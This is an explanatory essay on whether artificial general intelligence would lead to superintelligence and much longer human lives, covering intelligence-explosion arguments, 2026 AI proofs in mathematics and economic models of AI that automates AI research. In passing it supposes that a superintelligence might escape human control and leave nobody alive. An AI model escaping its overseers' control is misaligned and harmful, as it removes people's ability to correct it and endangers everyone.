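# Superintelligence and super-longevity as predicted results of artificial general intelligence: the arguments and the evidence

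## The two predicted outcomes and the steps that lead to them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can. Some researchers, company leaders and futurists predict that two larger changes would soon follow its arrival. One is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The other is super-longevity, meaning human lives far longer than today's, ranging from life expectancies of 120 to 150 years to lifespans with no fixed limit. The usual argument is that superintelligence would bring about super-longevity, because machines more capable than human biologists would work out how to slow or reverse ageing. But the two ideas have separate histories, and one could prove right without the other.

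### Where the two ideas came from

The prediction about machines goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that the survival of mankind depended on the early construction of a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He was concerned with the survival of the species, and his argument has no bearing on how long any one person lives.

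Long life was added to the prediction later, and at first only as a hope. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage and gave the runaway the name most people now use, the singularity. Near the end of the essay, he imagined humanity getting everything it could ask for from the event and wrote that immortality "would be achievable", but he offered no mechanism. He also counted human extinction among the possible results and doubted the value of immortality, because a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

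The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) linked the two outcomes much more closely in *The Singularity Is Near*. Within a few lines, he predicts that people will be able to "live as long as we want" and that the non-biological part of their intelligence will become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he predicts that biotechnology will first overcome most major diseases and slow ageing in the 2010s, though neither happened in that decade. Robots the size of blood cells would then repair the body from inside, and AI would reach the human level only after that. He attributes both outcomes to the exponential growth of information technology.

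Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform the human condition, have made a slogan of superintelligence and superlongevity. The philosopher David Pearce adds superhappiness and speaks of a "triple S" civilisation. IEET's *What is Transhumanism?* (2014) quotes him suggesting that working on longevity directly might not be the best way to achieve it, and that superintelligence could perhaps deliver it. In his July 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, Pearce uses "superintelligence" mostly to mean genetically rewritten humans with chips in their brains, rather than computers. He calls AI a game-changer for ageing and admits that he has no detailed genetic blueprint for fixing ageing.

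In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) states plainly that superintelligence would lead to long life. He expects it to accelerate medicine enormously, to the point of curing all diseases and returning the old to youthful vigour. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take superintelligence just as seriously, but their Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, lists a "cure" for ageing among the things a superintelligence might not be able to achieve, along with uploading human brains and reshaping matter at will with nanobots.

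### Two levels of ability and a speed

Writers use "AGI" to mean quite different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the definitions that forecasters use. Some are based on economically valuable tasks, some on whether a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, some on scores across ten domains of human cognition, and some on the effect on the whole economy. The choice of definition can move a forecast by years, since a system might pass cognitive tests long before it could do most jobs. The definition at the start of this section is based on the range of skilled intellectual work, so a system could meet it without having a body or having changed the economy.

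Superintelligence is a higher standard, and it covers a broad range of abilities. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises the literature for using AGI, superintelligence and Good's "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, and reserves "ultraintelligence" for a machine that can also improve its own architecture. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. By that standard, a machine equal to the best living scientist in one field would fall far short.

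An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, in which AI improves AI and years of advances happen in months or less. The term describes how fast AI might move from AGI to superintelligence, which are both levels of ability.

So superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from AGI: scaling up existing methods, switching to new ones, combining many AI agents into a collective, and recursive improvement, where AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Only recursive improvement has the feedback that Good described, but progress could be fast without it. By their estimates, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective compute (hardware, adjusted for how well the software uses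 it) by about eleven a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, although nobody knows how much ability each tenfold increase would add.

An intelligence explosion could also stop before it reached superintelligence. In an idealized mathematical model, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Real systems meet obstacles that slow their growth well before that, which produces an S-shaped curve. No one knows at what point progress in AI research would slow in this way.

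### What "living much longer" can mean

Three measures of longevity are easy to confuse. Life expectancy is the average length of life that a set of death rates implies; for the world today it is roughly 73 years at birth. Maximum lifespan is the longest life on record, 122 years. Healthy years are the years a person lives free of serious illness or disability. A vaccine that saves infants raises life expectancy substantially but does not change maximum lifespan. A cure for arthritis would add healthy years but lengthen life very little.

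The claim about longevity also has stronger and weaker versions, and people who argue over it often have different ones in mind. The weakest is that medicine will cure most major diseases, but people would still age and die of something else somewhat later. Bostrom includes a case much like this, in which ageing remains unsolved and the average person alive today can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40.

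A stronger claim is that medicine will slow ageing itself, so that people live to 120 or 150. If the average lifespan were 120, most people would live about as long as the longest-lived person on record.

The strongest claim is that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live 25 more years. If medicine stopped improving, at 61 she could expect a little over 24. At escape velocity, she could still expect at least 25 more years at 61, and at 70, as long as the pace held. Each treatment would only have to keep her alive until the next one arrived, so none would have to cure ageing.

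Even then people would die of accidents, infections and violence. Bostrom calculates how long people would live on average if rejuvenation held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. With a constant yearly risk, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, so it would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

Much of the apparent force of the argument for launching superintelligence comes from assuming the strongest of these longevity claims. Bostrom compares launching it at once with never launching it, and asks how large a risk of killing everyone would still leave people now alive with longer lives on average. If success gives them 1,400 years and never launching gives them 40, launching gives the longer average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of universal death. This is true for any x below about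 97%. If success gives them only 60 years, as in the modest case, the limit drops to about 33%.

### The prediction in six steps

Set out in order, the full prediction runs as follows.

1. AI can do AI research. It can choose questions, write the code, run experiments and interpret them well enough to replace much of what human researchers do. AGI would manage this by definition, but a more specialised system might manage it sooner.
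2. This accelerates AI progress. Extra researchers help only if nothing else holds up the work. If experiments have to wait for scarce chips, a million tireless AI researchers may spend most of their time in the queue.
3. The acceleration lasts until AI is far beyond humans. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, so each round of improvement has to add enough research ability to outrun the growing difficulty.
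4. Such AI speeds up biology. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has in mind a "compressed 21st century", with many decades of biological progress in a few years. Cells and mice, however, grow at their own pace.
5. Faster biology finds ways to slow ageing. Such ways have to exist, and to work in humans as well as in worms and mice.
6. The treatments reach people. Somebody has to test them, approve them, manufacture them and pay for them, in a society that has come through the arrival of superintelligence intact.

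Superintelligence through an intelligence explosion requires steps 1 to 3, and super-longevity produced by that superintelligence requires all six. The modest claim about longevity requires fewer steps, because biologists could cure most major diseases without completing step 5. Longevity escape velocity requires steps 5 and 6 to succeed repeatedly, each time before the benefits of the previous treatments run out.

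Either outcome could happen without the other. Steps 1 to 3 might all happen, but ageing might turn out to be many separate kinds of damage, each needing its own slow trial. The superintelligence might also escape human control and leave nobody alive to treat. Super-longevity could come without superintelligence if many AIs, each no cleverer than a good scientist, sped up biology enough to begin at step 4 without an intelligence explosion. Biologists might even reach step 5 with little help from AI, which is roughly the order of events Kurzweil expected in 2005.

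### Multiplying the probabilities

A prediction that depends on many steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six steps has an 80% chance. The chance that the first three all happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Adding the fourth step lowers it to 41%, the fifth to 33% and the sixth to 26%. This is a fair reason to be wary of stories that persuade by piling up plausible details.

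Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. These steps probably aren't independent, because they all depend on how far more and faster thinking can solve hard scientific problems, which is uncertain. For example, there could be two equally likely worlds, an easy one where such thinking solves these problems readily and each step has a 98% chance, and a hard one where it doesn't and each step has a 62% chance. Each step would still have an 80% chance on average, but all six would succeed 89% of the time in the easy world and 6% of the time in the hard one. That averages to 47%, nearly double the 26% that simple multiplication gives. Someone who had seen the first three steps succeed would also have good reason to think this was the easy world, and should put the chance of the remaining three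 at 80% rather than the 51% from simple multiplication.

Success at one step can also make a later step less likely. If a very fast intelligence explosion made people more likely to lose control of AI, success at step 3 would lower the odds of step 6. The probability of the whole route is therefore the product of each step's probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. Splitting a step in two and giving each half 80% can artificially lower the result. The product also covers only this route, so the probability of super-longevity by any route must be at least as high.

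### What kinds of evidence bear on which steps

Arguments from first principles bear mostly on steps 3, 4 and 5, since they concern whether minds far above the human level, or much faster progress in biology, are possible. Mathematical models bear on steps 2 and 3 by estimating how productive research must be for the acceleration to continue. Tests of AI systems on research tasks address step 1. Records from inside AI companies address steps 1 and 2 together, which matters because a model can do well on a test without making a laboratory any faster. Trend data could reveal an acceleration once it had begun. Clinical trials of drugs that AI helped to design give early information about steps 4 and 6. Death rates show how far ageing would have to slow to produce a given length of life, and experiments in animals and people show whether anything yet slows it that much. Surveys and forecasts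 cover every step, but they record people's judgments of the other evidence rather than test the steps themselves. There is no direct evidence on the passage from step 3 to step 4, because nobody has yet had a superintelligence to put to work on biology.

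## Arguments that machines could far exceed human intelligence

Two arguments for superintelligence do not depend on data about present AI. The first is that intelligence could go well above the human level, based on a comparison of brains and computers as physical devices. This argument concerns only what is possible. The second, from I. J. Good, is that machines could reach superintelligence by designing better machines.

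### Headroom above the brain

The headroom argument has three premises:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a physical organ that evolved under tight constraints.
2. Software escapes most of those constraints.
3. A mind that escaped them would be far more capable.

Few people dispute that the human brain is physically constrained. It has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares that firing rate with the two billion or so cycles a second of an ordinary processor. The comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because a neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one cycle, and a brain has some 86 billion neurons working at once. But the argument only requires that the human design fall well short of the best possible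 one. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit.

Software is easier to improve than a brain. Engineers can give a program more memory, move it to faster chips or run many copies as a team. A mathematician needs over twenty years of upbringing and training, and her skill is lost when she dies. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it quickly, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. The enormous amount of power that large data centres use limits software too, but a company can build another data centre.

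Most of the doubt concerns the third premise. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't, so speed alone is not enough. But a machine that starts at the level of a good scientist has an advantage over the dog, because scientists solve more problems when they have more time and more colleagues. A million fast copies of such a machine could do at least what a huge, well-informed research institute could do over many years. We can't tell by counting neurons and transistors whether they could also do things that no number of human scientists ever could.

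### Good's argument in Chalmers's form

Good argued in a couple of sentences that a machine surpassing people would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers broke the argument into stages so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower standard than AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The published paper defines these terms, though the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, complained at IEET that Chalmers had refused to define any of them.

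Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

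Chalmers gives two reasons for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate a machine. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Critics reply that the brain may use processes no computer can reproduce, or that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers answers that engineers could use unusual physical processes too, and that his argument concerns only what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

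Whether human-level AI leads to AI+, meaning AI that exceeds human level, depends on how people build it. Reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily extend the method to create more. Chalmers notes that getting better at reproducing would not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same weakness, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent could still argue that intelligence can't exceed the human level, or that a system trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

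The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's idea. Its central assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation can build a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows just over a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself.

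Speed is a separate kind of growth. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined human-level AIs that take two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, and claims only that the process could go a long way before reaching physical limits.

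### Whether intelligence is one quantity

These arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase. Many psychologists think a single general factor underlies human test scores, but the correlations between abilities in people may not hold in machines, so a system could be excellent at algebra and very bad at running a meeting.

Chalmers reformulated the argument to avoid the assumption. His version requires an ability, G, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. Programming might be one such ability. It also requires an ability people care about, H, that rises when G rises far enough. If both conditions hold, G will grow explosively, and H with it, unless something prevents it.

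This version of the argument withstands the objection but supports a weaker conclusion, because each ability needs its own evidence that it rises with G. Scientific reasoning plausibly rises with programming skill, but wisdom may not. A superintelligence must by definition greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, so an explosion in programming and a few related skills wouldn't be enough. Chalmers answers that an AI weak in some skill might still be able to design another AI that is strong in it. That may be true for skills someone can specify and measure, but he leaves open how many skills would improve along with G.

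### Intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, challenged Good's argument on different grounds in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always specialized for a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably do poorly, because much of what it is born with is suited to human hands, senses and company. Most of what a modern person can do also comes from outside the brain, from language, books, tools and other people. No individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own, and if people manage it, thousands of them will have done so together over generations. Chollet therefore thought Good was mistaken in assuming that the ability to design a better machine could come from a single machine.

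Chollet is right that much of human intelligence comes from culture, but this is a weaker objection to machines than it looks. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by the same books and tools but do not learn calculus, so what anyone gets out of a culture depends heavily on the brain. Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that the world is orderly enough for one set of mental tools to work in many different settings. People walked on the Moon, for example, with brains that evolved on the savannah. AI models also inherit human culture, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written, and many copies can work together. The remaining part of Chollet's objection is that new knowledge often has to come from the world, and an AI that needs a measurement must wait for it, as a person would.

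### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers that claim extraordinary and thinks its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

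Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but each doubling took far more money and labour. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove it. That's correct, but machines could change how many researchers there are. Research could keep up its pace for as long as the number of AI researchers grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and whether it would grow that fast is an empirical question.

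Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set further limits. These constraints are good reasons to doubt endless growth but weaker reasons to doubt superintelligence, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

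His last objection is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But the chess figures depend on the scale used. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and 800 points means about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Steady gains were also enough for chess programs to far surpass the world champion.

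Thorstad is more persuasive against Chalmers himself. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is mainly one comparison: Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he produced a computer where the average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, and is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines.

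How much this objection matters depends on the predicted speed of growth. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he says is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. That pace would still be compatible with predictions that only expect superintelligence within a few decades.

### Power and intelligence

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. An intelligent system without money, equipment or permission to act may accomplish very little. People today have much the same brains as people tens of thousands of years ago, but they have vastly more power because their technology and institutions are better. AI tools would also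 give humans more power, so comparing a superintelligence with an unaided human brain is misleading.

This objection mostly concerns what a superintelligence could do in the world, since a machine could far exceed human intelligence without having a laboratory. The objection would matter a great deal for longevity, where somebody has to run the trials, but much less for whether such a machine can exist.

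Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines have little room to outperform trained humans at some tasks, because chance limits everyone. No forecaster, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. The two predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If enough tasks are like this, no machine could meet the full definition of superintelligence, although one could still be far ahead of humans in science and engineering.

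Their disagreement with people who expect rapid change is narrower than it seems. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and their co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect a fast transition, agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Chess programs surpassed the best human players decades ago, but chess is a closed game with fixed rules. In 2026, AI systems surpassed human mathematicians on research problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

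The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the number of primes up to any number n stays within roughly the square root of n of a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

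In October OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak, but that the submission then passed their own stronger tests. They also report that it did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Proving existence is half of a million-dollar prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

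In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model found a space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so no smooth transformation turns one into the other. Lean accepted the central theorem.

These results refute some critics' claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, because nobody had these proofs for an AI to repeat. Critics could still argue that the models merely recombine known ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a specialist's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But human mathematicians build on existing work too, and they had the same material and did not find the proof. Some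 of the ideas also look new. In the autumn, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in computer science on which Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In 1965, Good had written that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination.

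People still contributed to the Riemann proof. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and doubts that Claude could have done it alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to a harder one and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what AI can do unaided. OpenAI's release in October of more than 370 results is better evidence, because Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

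Another complaint is that a proof nobody understands is hardly a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to give people insight, and 17 million lines of code do not. Mathematicians have good reason to want insight, and extracting the ideas may take them years. But the complaint is about what people gain from the result, not the machine's ability. If anything, a correct proof that the best human experts can't yet follow suggests the machine was far ahead of them.

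### Where answers are easy to check

In mathematics, unlike most fields, a computer can tell whether an answer is correct by checking the proof. Suppose a system produces a valid proof on one attempt in a hundred. If it makes 500 attempts and a perfect checker discards the failures, at least one valid proof will remain 99.3% of the time. Without a checker, someone who picked one of the same system's 500 attempts at random would be wrong 99% of the time. Developers can also use the checker during training, by rewarding the model whenever a proof passes.

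In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted in November that no AI mathematics result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, though several without one had. Even with a certificate, someone has to check that the theorem is the right one, as the Yang–Mills committee found.

Marcus concludes that the Riemann result may not carry over to medicine or business. Alpöge and Claude had Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years writing. Biologists have no comparable way to find out within minutes whether a drug will work in humans. Marcus likens the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The proof is more significant than this comparison suggests, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude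 is a general-purpose model. But he is right that superhuman ability in mathematics doesn't establish superhuman judgment in medicine, business or war.

Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the same feature. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. If he is right, the process Good described could begin without superhuman judgment in fields where answers are hard to check. However, AI research is only partly like mathematics. A researcher can score a small experiment within hours, but finding out whether an idea still works in the largest models takes an expensive training run.

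## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

A growing workforce of AI researchers could overcome the rising difficulty that Thorstad pointed to if it grew fast enough relative to that difficulty. Economists can compare the two growth rates with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity when each new idea is harder to find than the last. Several researchers have since applied the model to AI, which can also do the research that improves it.

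Most of their models concern a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, but a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, so a fast feedback loop would probably start with software.

### How the loop works

Suppose AI can do all the work of an AI researcher, and an improvement then doubles the efficiency of its software. The same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement. This workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly one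 working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

A huge workforce speeds up research at first, but progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The returns to research effort, written r, measure this as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative research effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as efficient.

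The dividing line is r = 1. To see why, suppose that nobody duplicates anyone else's effort:

1. One doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of software, so one doubling of software requires multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
3. After each doubling, the workforce is twice as large.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

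If r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, and progress continues at a steady pace. Each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if r is 1.26, and about 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8.

These small differences in r have a large effect over repeated doublings. Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time for the efficiency of training software at about 4.5 months. From that starting point, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take 45 months at a steady pace. With r = 1.26, they would take about 26 months, and the tenth would take just over five weeks. With r = 0.8, software would keep improving but ever more slowly. The tenth doubling would take 21 months, and all ten would take more than nine years.

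For r = 1.26, the doubling times add up to 4.5 months × (1 + 0.867 + 0.867² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.867), or about 34 months. Taken literally, this means that infinitely many doublings would happen in the eight months after the tenth. This is impossible, because a fixed stock of chips can do only a limited amount of computation, however good the software. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1. The formula might describe several years of progress well and then stop working.

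In the full version of the model, the rate at which software quality A improves is proportional to E^λ × A^(1−β). Here E is the amount of research labour, λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The worked example sets λ at 1.

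### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could redesign itself at every instant. In practice, people or AIs have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it makes a large difference to the mathematics.

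If the generation time can never fall below a week, at most 52 rounds fit in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI cannot reach infinite ability by any date, even if every round multiplies its ability by a million. To reach infinity at a finite date, the rounds have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit before it. Rounds that take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year don't shorten fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. If they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 … of a year, the sum never exceeds 1.65 years, and ability would become infinite within that time even if each round added only a fixed amount.

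Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research. Designing a successor to the best current chip-making machines takes decades. He thinks it quite plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, settle into very fast exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

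That would rule out a literal singularity, but Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise from data. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth that continued in that pattern would never reach infinity, although the simple equation would suggest that it was going to. The outcome depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, which can't be determined from a short period of data. Measured returns above 1 are therefore only limited evidence for an explosion, especially since the measurements are noisy and most estimates are close to the threshold.

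### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes this comparison for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It uses the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and measures software improvement with earlier estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance had fallen.

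Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a separate estimate from computer-vision data in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied computer chess. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, brings these figures together:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
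|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning is wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1.

The chess estimate is the lowest, and chess also has the best data on output. Programs have played rated games for decades, so researchers can track their strength year by year. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant. But chess is a single game, and ideas for playing it better may have run out sooner than ideas for making general-purpose AI.

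Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. If total effort across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than the count suggests, the true r is higher. But Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates come from years when computing power was also growing very fast. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains at high computing power and relatively small ones at low. With the stock of chips fixed, r could be lower than it was in the past.

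Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96.

The weight on computing matters even more for the future. If two-thirds of research input is computing and the chips are fixed, doubling the AI workforce doubles only the remaining third. In the standard formula for combining the two, this divides the effective r by three. Even the estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others would also be below 1. Ho and Whitfill treat this as one baseline case, but it shows how much the published values of r depend on assuming that labour alone can drive research.

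### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the higher estimates were right, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's central figures for the three fields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4). Each doubling of software would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

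This result starts from the full automation of AI research and assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears. It also relies on the estimated λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. That would mean researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic and attribute them to limited data. With λ at 1 and r at 1.26, the same calculation gives two and a half years instead of one and a half. That is still very fast, but the date is sensitive to poorly measured figures.

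### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The models so far assume that enough weak researchers can match a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this would mean enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which is how much research an AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

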